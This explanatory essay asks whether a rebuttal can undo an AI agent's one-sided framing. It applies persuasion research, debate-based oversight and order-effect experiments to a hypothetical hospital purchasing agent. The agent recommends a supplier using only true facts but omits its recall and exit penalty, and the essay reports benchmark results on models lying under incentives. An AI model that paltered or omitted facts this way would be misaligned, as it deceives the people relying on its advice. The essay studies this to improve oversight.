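# Whether a rebuttal can undo one-sided framing by an AI: the evidence from persuasion research

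## What one-sided framing is and what a rebuttal would have to achieve

One-sided framing means presenting a question through selected reasons or emphasis that favour one answer, whether or not each statement is true. Lawyers and salespeople do this as part of their jobs. AI systems can do it too, which matters more as people give them work that ends in a recommendation. One proposed safeguard is to give the decision-maker, before they decide, a rebuttal that answers the framing and argues the other side. Whether this works is largely a question about human judgment, and psychologists studied versions of that question long before language models existed.

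In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs its purchasing with an AI agent, a language model that can look things up and carry out tasks on its own. The agent asks a manager to approve a new supplier of infusion pumps and gives four reasons, all true: the pumps cost 12% less, delivery takes three days instead of ten, the nurses who tried them preferred the display, and the supplier trains staff for free. The agent leaves out that the supplier recalled a batch last year over a dosing fault, and that the contract carries a heavy penalty for leaving within five years. Before the manager signs, a second AI system with access to the same files replies by pointing out the recall and the penalty.

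The purchasing agent misleads the manager without saying anything false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive. The agent does some of both, and it need not have planned to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count an output as deceptive if it systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. Whether it came from a goal or only a habit from training is, for them, a separate question. An agent rewarded in training for savings might leave out the recall, and so might one that already had a leaning before it read the files. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents can reach different conclusions from identical data in high-stakes analysis tasks,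 and warns that the difference may come from prior beliefs that appear neither in the task nor in the record of the decision. The manager would not be able to see such a leaning in the recommendation.

### Why checking the facts is not enough

A fact-checker who went through the agent's message line by line would find no errors. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of logic-based methods for fact-checking, acknowledge that such methods are limited because a claim can be logically sound and still mislead when readers infer more than the premises support. The manager infers from four good reasons that there is nothing serious on the other side, though no sentence in the message says so. The survey's examples include a genuine quotation with its qualifying sentence removed and a real statistic attached to the wrong population. A checker who inspects only the quoted words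 or the number finds nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how they relate to the claim and the context.

Fact-checkers can sometimes catch such framing. The truth scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) has a "half true" label for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details, and a "mostly false" label for those that contain some truth but ignore critical facts. But a checker can apply these labels only after finding out what is missing, which takes most of the effort.

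Models often fail to notice an omission even when they have the missing material. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested this with news previews, each a headline and an image, paired with the full article. They call a preview misleading when it gives a substantially different impression of the event from the one the article supports. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, caught 42% of the misleading previews, and a version about thirty times larger caught 76%. A variant of the small model that reasons at length before answering caught 71%, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of the fair previews, compared with 5% for the original. These are 2025 models, and stronger ones may well do better. The task is harder without the fuller context. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often recover a message's likely interpretation and intent from the claim and some context,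 but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

Most tests of AI honesty don't measure one-sided framing. Shi and colleagues sort misleading outputs into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", or technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. A practical reason is that someone has to specify what the model should have mentioned to score an omission, and judge what a reader would infer to score a distortion.

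*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that draws the line where it usually falls, at false claims. It confirms that a customer-service agent knows customers are owed something, such as a refund, and then puts the agent under pressure to deny it to them. Given an incentive but no instruction to lie, GPT-5.5 made no false claims in the scored dialogues and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. The main score counts a lie only when the grader can quote a false claim, so an agent that used true remarks to steer the customer away from the refund would pass.

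### Where the idea of an AI opponent comes from

If the problem is what a message leaves out, an obvious remedy is to bring in someone with a reason to look for it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take short turns arguing over "a question or proposed action", after which a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on their claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, Bali looks like a better holiday than Alaska until the opposing agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time.

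Debate appeals to a hospital manager because, like the judge who did not have to think of the passport, she need not know where to look as long as the second system does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems. But Irving and colleagues designed it mainly as a way to train AI, and wrote that a trained system could answer without a debate at the moment of use. Later work on debate as a safety measure still relies partly on training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage and further training can correct the system. A five-year contract for infusion pumps fits that assumption poorly, because the manager decides once and further training cannot undo her decision.

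The central claim is also about lies, but the purchasing agent told none. The second system has to persuade the manager that two facts outweigh four others, which is more a matter of weighing facts than of refuting them. About six months after *AI safety via debate*, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions that bear directly on the supplier case. It asked whether the assumption behind *AI safety via debate* holds outside easily fact-checkable statements, and whether people can judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

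Experimenters usually compare AI debate with consultancy. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. A manager who hears only the purchasing agent is in a situation close to consultancy, except that nobody has told her the agent may be arguing for an assigned answer.

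### The terms, applied to the supplier case

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if one speaker argues for a position and also mentions the opposing arguments. The purchasing agent's message would have been two-sided if the agent had mentioned the recall. A two-sided message is refutational if the speaker also answers the opposing arguments, for example by saying that the supplier has since replaced the faulty part, and non-refutational if the speaker only mentions them.

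Other measures come before the framing. In a forewarning, a colleague tells the manager that the agent is going to push for the new supplier, but gives no counterarguments. In inoculation, or prebunking, the colleague gives the warning and also presents a weakened form of the coming argument, or of the technique behind it, and answers it.

Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. People often keep relying on the claim in later reasoning even after a credible source has corrected it, which is called the continued-influence effect. The purchasing agent made no false claim, so research on debunking applies to the case only by analogy.

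The order of the messages also matters. People may give more weight to what they heard first (primacy) or to what they heard last (recency). Primacy hurts a rebuttal that comes second, while recency helps it, and theories of judgment differ on which effect should be stronger. People can also mistake fluency, the ease of reading or understanding a statement, for a sign of truth. A smoothly written recommendation may therefore seem more credible whatever its content.

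### Three meanings of "balance restored"

Suppose the manager rates her inclination to approve the change on a scale from 0 to 100. She starts at 50, moves to 62 after the agent's message, and comes down to 54 after the rebuttal. (All these figures are invented.) The most natural test asks whether her judgment has returned to where it stood before the framing. Residual influence, the share of the framing's effect that remains after the rebuttal, puts a number on it:

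$$\text{residual influence} = \frac{\text{after rebuttal} - \text{baseline}}{\text{after framing} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{54 - 50}{62 - 50} = \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.33$$

A third of the effect is left. A ratio of zero would mean the manager is back at 50. A negative ratio means the rebuttal pushed her past her starting point; for example, a final rating of 47 gives −3/12, or −0.25. A ratio above one means the rebuttal backfired and left her keener than the framing alone did. The ratio is unreliable when the framing barely moved anyone, because a point or two of noise can then be as large as the effect itself. An average of zero also doesn't show that everyone returned to 50, since half of a group could have ended at 40 and the other half at 60.

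Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the difference between two groups into a standardised effect, *d*. They divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If managers' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a framing that raises the average from 50 to 62 has a *d* of 12/20, or 0.6. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average manager who heard the framing would give a higher rating than about 73% of those who did not hear it. The 4 points that remain after the rebuttal give a *d* of 0.2, which lowers that share to 58%. If the standard deviation were 40 points instead, the same 12-point shift would have a *d* of only 0.3, because *d* depends on how much the audience's ratings vary as well as on how far the message moves them.

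Returning the manager to her baseline of 50 would be the right target if the agent had invented its four reasons. In the supplier case, though, the reasons are true, and she started at 50 without knowing that the pumps were cheaper or that the nurses liked them. To go back to 50, she would have to ignore four facts that bear on the decision, along with whatever the rebuttal taught her. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly describes appropriate reliance as using AI advice when it is helpful and rejecting it when it is not. A related term, discernment, means the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones, as distinct from general distrust. If the rebuttal made the manager suspicious of everything the agent wrote, she might return to exactly 50 without showing any discernment.

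A better comparison is the both-sides benchmark, which is the average judgment of comparable people who received both sides together. Suppose managers who read all six facts on one page average 40, because a dosing fault is serious in a hospital. The framing alone would have made the manager 22 points too favourable, and at 54 she is still 14 points too favourable. Nearly two thirds of the error therefore remains, compared with a third under the residual-influence formula, and a rebuttal that brought her back to 50 would still have left her 10 points too favourable. If instead the recall was minor and the benchmark is 56, the same manager at 54 is slightly too sceptical, and the "remaining third" is not an error. Li and colleagues' test of news previews uses the same logic, comparing the impression from a partial account with the impression from the full one.

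People who receive both sides together still read one of them first, so experimenters need to vary the order, or the benchmark will contain the effect they want to measure. The benchmark also does not test whether the messages are accurate. If the second system exaggerates the recall, or leaves out that the supplier fixed the fault, readers of both sides may agree closely with one another and all be wrong.

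That is why we should ask whether judgments become more accurate and better calibrated. A well-calibrated person's confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence turn out to be right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to a wrong answer scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 60% scores 0.36. This difference matters for oversight. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities so that they could express doubt. It argued that debate stays useful when some questions cannot be settled, provided that judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit.

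Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after a debate. Scoring judges this way requires questions with known answers. Nobody knows how the pumps will perform over five years when the hospital manager signs, so the both-sides benchmark is usually the best standard available for a decision like hers.

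## What theories of judgment predict about a late rebuttal

The both-sides benchmark assumes that order should not matter, so the hospital manager should reach the same judgment whether the purchasing agent or the second system goes first. Probability theory supports that assumption. Psychological theories of judgment mostly describe how order does affect people's judgments, but they disagree about whether the first or the last argument has more influence.

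### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian reasoner expresses a belief as odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the new evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if it were false. Suppose the manager starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, that switching supplier is the right decision. She judges that the agent's four facts are twice as likely to hold for a supplier worth switching to as for one that is not, and that the recall and the exit penalty are only a third as likely. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

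$$\ln 1 + \ln 2 + \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0 + 0.69 - 1.10 = -0.41$$

Log odds of −0.41 correspond to odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. She goes from 50% to 67% and then to 40%. If she hears the rebuttal first, she drops to 25% and then rises to 40%, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the two messages overlap, she has to work out what the second adds to the first, but the total is still the same in either order.

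A Bayesian therefore shows no residual influence when measured against the both-sides benchmark. The baseline formula gives (40 − 50)/(66.7 − 50), or −0.6, which is correct here because the rebuttal was the stronger message.

The order of evidence often affects people's judgments, contrary to the simple Bayesian prediction. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. They ended at 0.51 if the laboratory results came last and at 0.59 if the history and physical examination came last. A Bayesian model could account for this by treating the order itself as evidence, but Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) object in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* that this is post hoc, since it doesn't predict when primacy, recency or neither will occur.

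A small change to the rule produces recency. In the weighted model that *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tests, people give too little weight to what they already believe. If the manager halves her existing log odds before adding each new message, she ends at 32% when the rebuttal comes last and at 54% when the framing does. Underweighting all new evidence by the same proportion does not produce recency, because it reduces both speakers' influence equally.

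### Suspicion of a speaker who selects

The calculation so far treats the agent's four facts as a random sample from the files. A listener who knows that the agent picked them should also ask what the agent left out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed speakers who can withhold facts but cannot forge them. Suppose the agent is pushing for the supplier's approval and can document whether its safety record is good, mixed or bad. If the record were good, the agent would show it, so silence rules out a good record. If the record were mixed, the agent would have reason to show it too, since the manager would otherwise assume it was as likely to be bad. The manager can therefore infer from silence that the record is bad, before anyone has replied.

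This works only if she knows which way the agent leans, knows that it has the safety record, and thinks to ask about it. In the supplier case she may know none of this. Most people have a rough sense of how persuaders operate, which psychologists call persuasion knowledge, but inferring a recall because the agent didn't mention one requires much more.

Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between informed speakers can lead even a naive listener to the decision that full information would produce, provided that for every wrong decision some speaker prefers the right one and can prove the missing facts. The second system meets this condition if it has the same files and its developers rewarded it for finding faults, but not if both systems picked up the same leaning in training or if the recall is missing from the files.

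*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) models persuaders who choose what evidence to produce as well as what to pass on. In this model, more competition cannot reduce the information revealed, as long as any one persuader can add whatever is missing. But *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) shows that this guarantee can fail when persuaders speak in turn instead of simultaneously, as they do when a rebuttal comes late. These models also assume that listeners weigh the facts correctly once they have them, which psychologists doubt.

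The same suspicion can make the rebuttal backfire. Suppose the manager expects the second system to find a serious fault with 80% of unsuitable suppliers and 20% of suitable ones. It searches the files and objects only to the colour of the casing. Finding nothing serious is four times as likely if the supplier is suitable (80% against 20%), so the reply raises her probability that the supplier is suitable from 67% after the framing (odds of 2 to 1) to 89% (8 to 1). McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, found this kind of backfire in experiments on two-sided disputes. A case that people considered weak support for one side when they judged it alone often raised their confidence in the other side, especially if the first case had been strong. When the weak case was clearly unbiased, it raised confidence in the side it supported.

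### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed that people keep a single current belief and adjust it as each item of evidence arrives:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here $S_k$ is the belief after item *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s(x_k)$ is the strength of that item, from −1 to +1. *R* is a reference point, which is zero when people simply ask whether an item counts for or against the hypothesis. The weight $w_k$ depends on the current belief:

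$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if the item counts against} \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if the item counts in favour} \end{cases}$$

The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. The weights create a contrast effect, in which the stronger the current belief is, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*).

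Suppose the manager starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and the framing and the rebuttal are equally strong, at +0.6 and −0.6. The framing closes 60% of the distance to certainty, and the rebuttal then removes 60% of everything she has:

$$0.5 + (1 - 0.5)(0.6) = 0.8, \qquad 0.8 - (0.8)(0.6) = 0.32$$

In the reverse order her belief falls to 0.2 and then recovers to 0.2 + (0.8)(0.6) = 0.68, so in both orders she ends up on the last speaker's side. Wherever she starts, the gap between the two final beliefs is αβ times the product of the two messages' strengths, ignoring signs, which here is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two forceful messages should therefore produce more recency than two mild ones, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value. If both items point the same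 way, the algebra gives no order effect.

Under this model, the danger is that the rebuttal overcorrects. Evidence of equal strength on both sides should leave the manager at 0.5, but she ends at 0.32. Her residual influence is (0.32 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = −0.6, the same as in the Bayesian example, where it did not reflect an error. Researchers need a both-sides benchmark to distinguish the two cases.

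The model predicts primacy, an advantage for the first speaker, when the material is short and simple and people give one judgment at the end. They anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the rest. For complex material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even with a single final judgment. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that holding all of this material in mind is too demanding, so people update as they go.

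Primacy also becomes more likely in long series. *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* quotes Hogarth and Einhorn as expecting beliefs to become "less sensitive to the impact of new information" as evidence accumulates. If the manager's sensitivity to negative evidence has fallen to 0.5 by the time the rebuttal arrives, her belief falls from 0.8 only to 0.8 − (0.5)(0.8)(0.6) = 0.56, and the framing keeps some of its effect. Her sensitivity would have to be 0.625 for the rebuttal to cancel the framing exactly. A single recommendation about infusion pumps is short but complex, so the model favours the rebuttal. It would favour the rebuttal less if the agent had sent her encouraging updates about the supplier for three months.

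McKenzie and colleagues argued that models of this type cannot explain why a weak second case backfires, and suggested a more demanding reference point. If the manager expects a rebuttal at least as strong as −0.3 and gets one of −0.1, then $s(x_k) - R$ is +0.2, and the negative message raises her belief.

### Coherence and stories

The belief-adjustment model gives each item of evidence a fixed strength and lets its weight vary, while coherence theories let its apparent strength vary too. *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) summarises Simon and Holyoak's account, in which evidence pushes people towards a conclusion and the emerging conclusion changes how they see the evidence. In Simon and Holyoak's experiments, people rated pieces of evidence in unrelated vignettes and then saw equivalent evidence in a trial. The early ratings were largely uncorrelated, but by the end each person's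 ratings had shifted to support their verdict. Nearly everyone was highly confident, although about half convicted and half acquitted.

This gives the first speaker an advantage. If the manager already leans towards the new supplier when she hears about the recall, she can read it as a sign that the company takes faults seriously. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found a similar pattern with existing attitudes. People rated arguments about affirmative action and gun control as stronger when the arguments matched their own views.

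But coherence does not have to produce primacy. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, point out that people are attending to late evidence while they settle on an interpretation, which can give it more influence. The outcome then depends on whether this effect is larger than the advantage of early evidence. Researchers also often cite confirmation bias as the cause of primacy, but the formal model in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* links it to recency instead.

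*Sequential information processing in persuasion* predicts that the effect of a late rebuttal depends on how ambiguous it is. People interpret later information to fit their earlier inferences if they can, and if they cannot, the contrast makes the later information count for more. The manager can dismiss the exit penalty as a standard contract term, but a dosing fault in an infusion pump is much harder to explain away, and the contrast with four paragraphs of good news may give it more weight.

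If a leaning hardens over time, a prompt rebuttal should work better than a delayed one. Carbone tested this with mock jurors and found only weak support. Hearing the defence immediately after the prosecution, rather than after a delay, reduced coherence effects marginally (*p* = .09), and only among those who acquitted. In another of his studies, jurors' interim leanings biased how they read ambiguous evidence, and asking them to play devil's advocate did not help. This is mildly encouraging for rebuttal by an outside opponent, if only because it suggests people are poor at arguing against their own leanings.

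Coherence can also extend the effect of a successful rebuttal to claims it didn't address. In experiments by Lagnado and Harvey, which Wojciechowski and colleagues describe, discrediting one item of evidence also lowered mock jurors' belief in an earlier item that supported the same conclusion, even if the two were unrelated. If a rebuttal discredits one of an agent's four claims, people might also believe the other three less.

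In Pennington and Hastie's closely related story model, jurors arrange the evidence into causal stories and pick the verdict that matches the best one. The best story covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good rival. Which side spoke first should therefore matter little, at least if people judge once at the end. Qiao and Lagnado use that prediction to distinguish the story model from belief adjustment. Whether the rebuttal contains a story should matter more. "There was a recall and there is an exit penalty" only lists two facts. "A supplier with quality problems is discounting heavily to win hospitals and then locking them in" explains both, and also turns the low price and the free training into evidence for the rebuttal.

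The story model also suggests that people may switch between accounts instead of averaging them. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave people competing explanations of how some data arose. The most common rule was to put full weight on the explanation that fit best. If managers do this, they will switch fully to the rebuttal if it fits even slightly better than the AI's account, and otherwise it will not change their judgment.

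### Running tallies, memory and effort

These accounts leave open what the manager still remembers when the rebuttal arrives. Hastie and Park (1986) drew the standard distinction between on-line and memory-based judgment. In on-line judgment, people update an overall evaluation as they read and may then forget the reasons behind it. In memory-based judgment, they form an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind.

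A manager who knows she must approve or reject the contract probably judges on-line, updating her impression as she reads. By Thursday she remembers that the new pumps seemed good, but not exactly why. If the second system then shows that the nurses tried the display for only ten minutes, she may agree and still be unable to subtract what that point added to her impression. Because she has forgotten the details behind the impression, the rebuttal has to outweigh it as a whole.

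Timing matters more when judgment is memory-based. Suppose a message's strength in a reader's memory is 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the number of days since she read it (the formula is only an illustration). She reads the framing on Monday and the rebuttal on Thursday. If she decides on Thursday, the framing has a strength of 1/4 and the rebuttal has a strength of 1. If she decides 20 days later, the strengths are nearly equal, at 1/24 and 1/21. The rebuttal's advantage should therefore be large at first and fade with delay, and her judgment should depend on which arguments she can recall. An on-line impression should depend much less on recall.

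The effort a reader makes complicates both cases. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986) holds that people who think hard about a message respond to the quality of its arguments and form attitudes that resist later attack. People who think less rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or how smoothly the text reads. A conscientious manager might therefore be harder than a careless one to win back from a well-argued framing. A study by Kassin and colleagues, reviewed by Engel and colleagues, hints at this. People who enjoy effortful thinking were swayed more by a lawyer's explanation that came before an ambiguous piece of evidence, while others were swayed more by one that came after it. But a careful reader also gives a strong rebuttal a proper hearing and is the most likely to notice a weak one, so effort alone does not determine whether a rebuttal succeeds.

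### Gaps in an explanation

Mental-model accounts focus on what the rebuttal contains rather than when it comes. People build a causal model of a situation. Johnson and Seifert (1994) argued in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* that a correction often fails because it removes a cause from this model without supplying another. People keep using the discredited cause because they prefer a flawed explanation to an incomplete one.

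Suppose the purchasing agent had also written that nurses make dosing errors because the current pumps have a confusing display. The second system replies that wards with clearer displays have just as many errors. The manager accepts this and, if asked, says the display is not to blame. But she still doesn't know what causes the errors, and when she thinks about how to reduce them, a better display comes to mind. If the second system adds that the errors cluster on understaffed night shifts, she has another explanation to replace the display.

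The original supplier case is easier to correct because the rebuttal only adds two facts and leaves nothing unexplained. The theory predicts that framing will be hard to undo mainly when it explains something, as recommendations often do ("costs are up because of the old contract").

### The predictions side by side

| Account | Framing first, rebuttal last | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
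| Bayesian updating | Same judgment as in the reverse order | The strength of the evidence, and what the listener infers from omissions |
| Belief adjustment | Rebuttal counts for more if people update step by step or the material is complex | A single final judgment on short, simple material, or a long series, favours the framing |
| Coherence | Either message can gain | An ambiguous rebuttal favours the framing; an unmistakable one does not |
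| Story model | Which side went first matters little | Whether the rebuttal offers a better story |
| On-line judgment | Framing survives as a general impression | Rebutting before the impression forms; forgetting the reasons changes little |
| Memory-based judgment | Rebuttal counts for more if the decision follows at once | A delay before the decision evens things out |
| Mental models | Framing survives if the rebuttal removes a cause and leaves a gap | An alternative explanation |

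A recency effect alone does not distinguish between these accounts, because several of them are consistent with it. Adding a delay between the rebuttal and the decision is more informative. If the rebuttal's advantage disappears after the delay, the advantage probably came from memory.

Asking half the participants for a provisional judgment after the framing also helps. Engel and colleagues reasoned that stating a leaning should strengthen the early interpretation and so favour primacy. In the belief-adjustment model, the same request encourages step-by-step updating and so favours recency. A hospital could use the result to decide whether its form should ask the manager for her initial view before showing her the rebuttal.

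Experimenters can also ask people how strong each piece of evidence seems and calculate what a Bayesian with those ratings would believe. Qiao and Lagnado did this with people who judged a criminal case step by step. Final beliefs depended on the order of the evidence but did not differ reliably from the Bayesian predictions. If that result holds up, people combined the evidence reasonably well, and the order affected how strong each piece looked to them.

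## Experiments in which people hear one side and then the other

A rebuttal has less to undo if people discount a one-sided account on their own. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people do this when it is about as easy as it could be. The participants knew they had only half of the arguments, had no stake in the dispute and could guess most of what was missing.

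### Knowing that half the case is missing

The study used six short legal cases, including one in which a union official sues a drugstore chain for false arrest. Every student read a paragraph of background. One group, the jurors, then read both sides' arguments and voted. The other students read only the plaintiff's arguments for some cases and only the defendant's for others, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. They were told repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so someone who had read the union official's complaint could work out roughly how the store would reply.

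The predictions still leaned towards whichever side the students had read. On average, they expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. The jurors' own predictions averaged 11.3. When Brenner and colleagues replaced the written arguments with four-minute speeches by actors playing lawyers, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to about 5.

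The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those with one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors, 10.4 votes wide against 11.1 in the written version and 7.9 against 8.6 in the video version. The difference is small, but their ranges should have been wider, because missing half of the arguments should make a prediction less certain. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is, and a one-sided account is very consistent.

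People who saw only one side were also generally less accurate. In the written version, those who read the plaintiff's side missed the real vote by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for both the jurors and those who read the defendant's side. The defendant's readers probably matched the jurors by luck. The jurors overestimated the plaintiff's votes by nearly two in 20, so a bias towards the defendant brought predictions closer to the real count. In the video version, the jurors were only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

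The bias was largest when both sides had persuasive and evenly matched arguments. Six cases are too few to put much weight on that pattern, but it makes sense. If it holds, people discount one-sided arguments least when the other side has a strong case.

In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the students, before they made their prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question removed more than half of the bias, reducing the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so it seems they had mostly failed to think about the other side, rather than thinking about it and underrating it. A hospital could add such a question to its approval form at almost no cost. It would help less in the supplier case,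 because the manager can't learn that there was a recall by thinking about the other side.

### When the missing side arrives

The students in those experiments knew that something was missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, ran an experiment much closer to the supplier case, because nobody told the participants that they might be missing information. They recruited 1,261 Americans online to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

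In the control group, 55% recommended merging. Among people who had read only the case for merging, 88% recommended it, and among people who had read only the case for staying separate, 23% did. The one-sided readers felt just as competent to decide as the control group, and rated their information just as adequate. They were also more confident in their recommendations (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale, *d* = 0.30).

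Half of each one-sided group then read a second article with the arguments they had missed, and made their recommendation again. Most kept their first answer, with 64% doing so among those who had started with the case for merging and 68% among those who had started with the case for staying separate. Even so, both groups ended up recommending the merger at about the same rate as the control group. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected each group to keep favouring the side it had read first more than the control group did, because they thought early opinions would be hard to reverse.

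These two results look contradictory, but simple arithmetic reconciles them. Of every 100 people who started with the case for merging, 88 recommended it at first, and 36 of the 100 later changed their answer. If all 36 moved towards the side they had just read, 52 were left recommending the merger. Of every 100 people who started with the other case, 23 recommended merging at first and 32 changed their answer, which gives 55 if they all moved the same way:

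$$88 - 36 = 52, \qquad 23 + 32 = 55$$

Both figures are close to the control group's 55. Each person who switched in the opposite direction would shift the total by two, so at most a few people can have done so.

The share of people who keep their first answer is therefore a poor measure of residual influence. More than half of the people who first read the case for merging would have recommended merging anyway if they had read everything at once, as the control group did, so keeping that answer was not an error for them. Only about a third needed to change their answer to match the control group, and about that many did. Measured against the control group, residual influence is (52 − 55)/(88 − 55), or about −0.1, in one group and zero in the other. Each group had only about 230 people, so chance could hide a residual influence of perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the original effect. Confidence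 also fell from 71 to 67, most of the way to the control group's 65.

This result is encouraging for rebuttals, but the conditions were favourable. People read the second article within minutes of the first, and nobody had an existing opinion about the fictional school. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in which people with firm views became more polarised after reading mixed evidence. A hospital manager probably has no firm views about infusion pump suppliers, so she is more like the people who read about the school. The second article also presented opposing arguments without answering the first, so the experiment tests something slightly weaker than a rebuttal.

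### Which side gains from the order

The missing side always came last in the school experiment, so recency could have helped it. But a strong recency effect should have pushed both groups past the control group, and that did not happen. Brenner and colleagues also found no reliable difference between jurors who read the plaintiff's arguments first and those who read the defendant's first. When people read both sides in one sitting and judge immediately, the order sometimes makes little difference.

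Delay can change which side has more influence. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes the classic experiment, which Miller and Campbell published in 1959. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all of the plaintiff's material came in one block and all of the defendant's in another. People who heard the blocks back to back and judged at once showed no order effect. Those who heard them back to back but judged a week later were influenced more by the first block. Those who heard the blocks a week apart and judged right after the second were influenced more by the second.

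Forgetting easily explains the recency effect, because the first block was a week old when people judged and the second was fresh. It explains the primacy effect less well, because forgetting should even out the two blocks, not put the first ahead. Something else must favour the first block, perhaps that people pay closer attention while a case is new. Whatever the explanation, a manager who reads the rebuttal and decides the same day gives it a better chance of working than one who files both messages and returns to them a week later.

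Recency can also appear within a single sitting. Engel and colleagues, working in Bonn, gave mock jurors the case of an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. The jurors saw each item of evidence once, on a screen, and could not go back. In the second of two studies, 332 people saw the incriminating evidence first, the exculpating evidence first, or a mixture throughout. Engel and colleagues asked about half of them for a provisional verdict midway. These are the results for that half:

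| Order of evidence | Leaned towards conviction midway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Exculpating first | 12% | 58% |

The group that heard the incriminating evidence first ended up less inclined to convict than the group that heard the exculpating evidence first. The later evidence more than cancelled the early leaning. Measured against the mixed order, residual influence was about −0.8 when the incriminating evidence came first and −0.4 when the exculpating evidence did. Estimates of the probability of guilt moved less than verdicts, ending at 53%, 60% and 64% across the three groups.

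Overcorrection of this kind can make judgments worse. Engel and colleagues chose a version of the case in which the evidence, correctly combined, made guilt more than 99.9% probable, so jurors who heard the exculpatory evidence last were furthest from the right answer. The evidence that order affects verdicts is not very strong. In the first study, with 221 people, the difference between the incriminating-first and mixed orders was significant for estimates of guilt but not for verdicts. In the second study, the same comparison was borderline for verdicts, but the difference between the two extreme orders was clear.

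Giving a provisional verdict did not detectably increase or decrease the order effect, although there are theories that predict each. This suggests that it matters little whether a hospital manager gives her initial view on a form before seeing the rebuttal.

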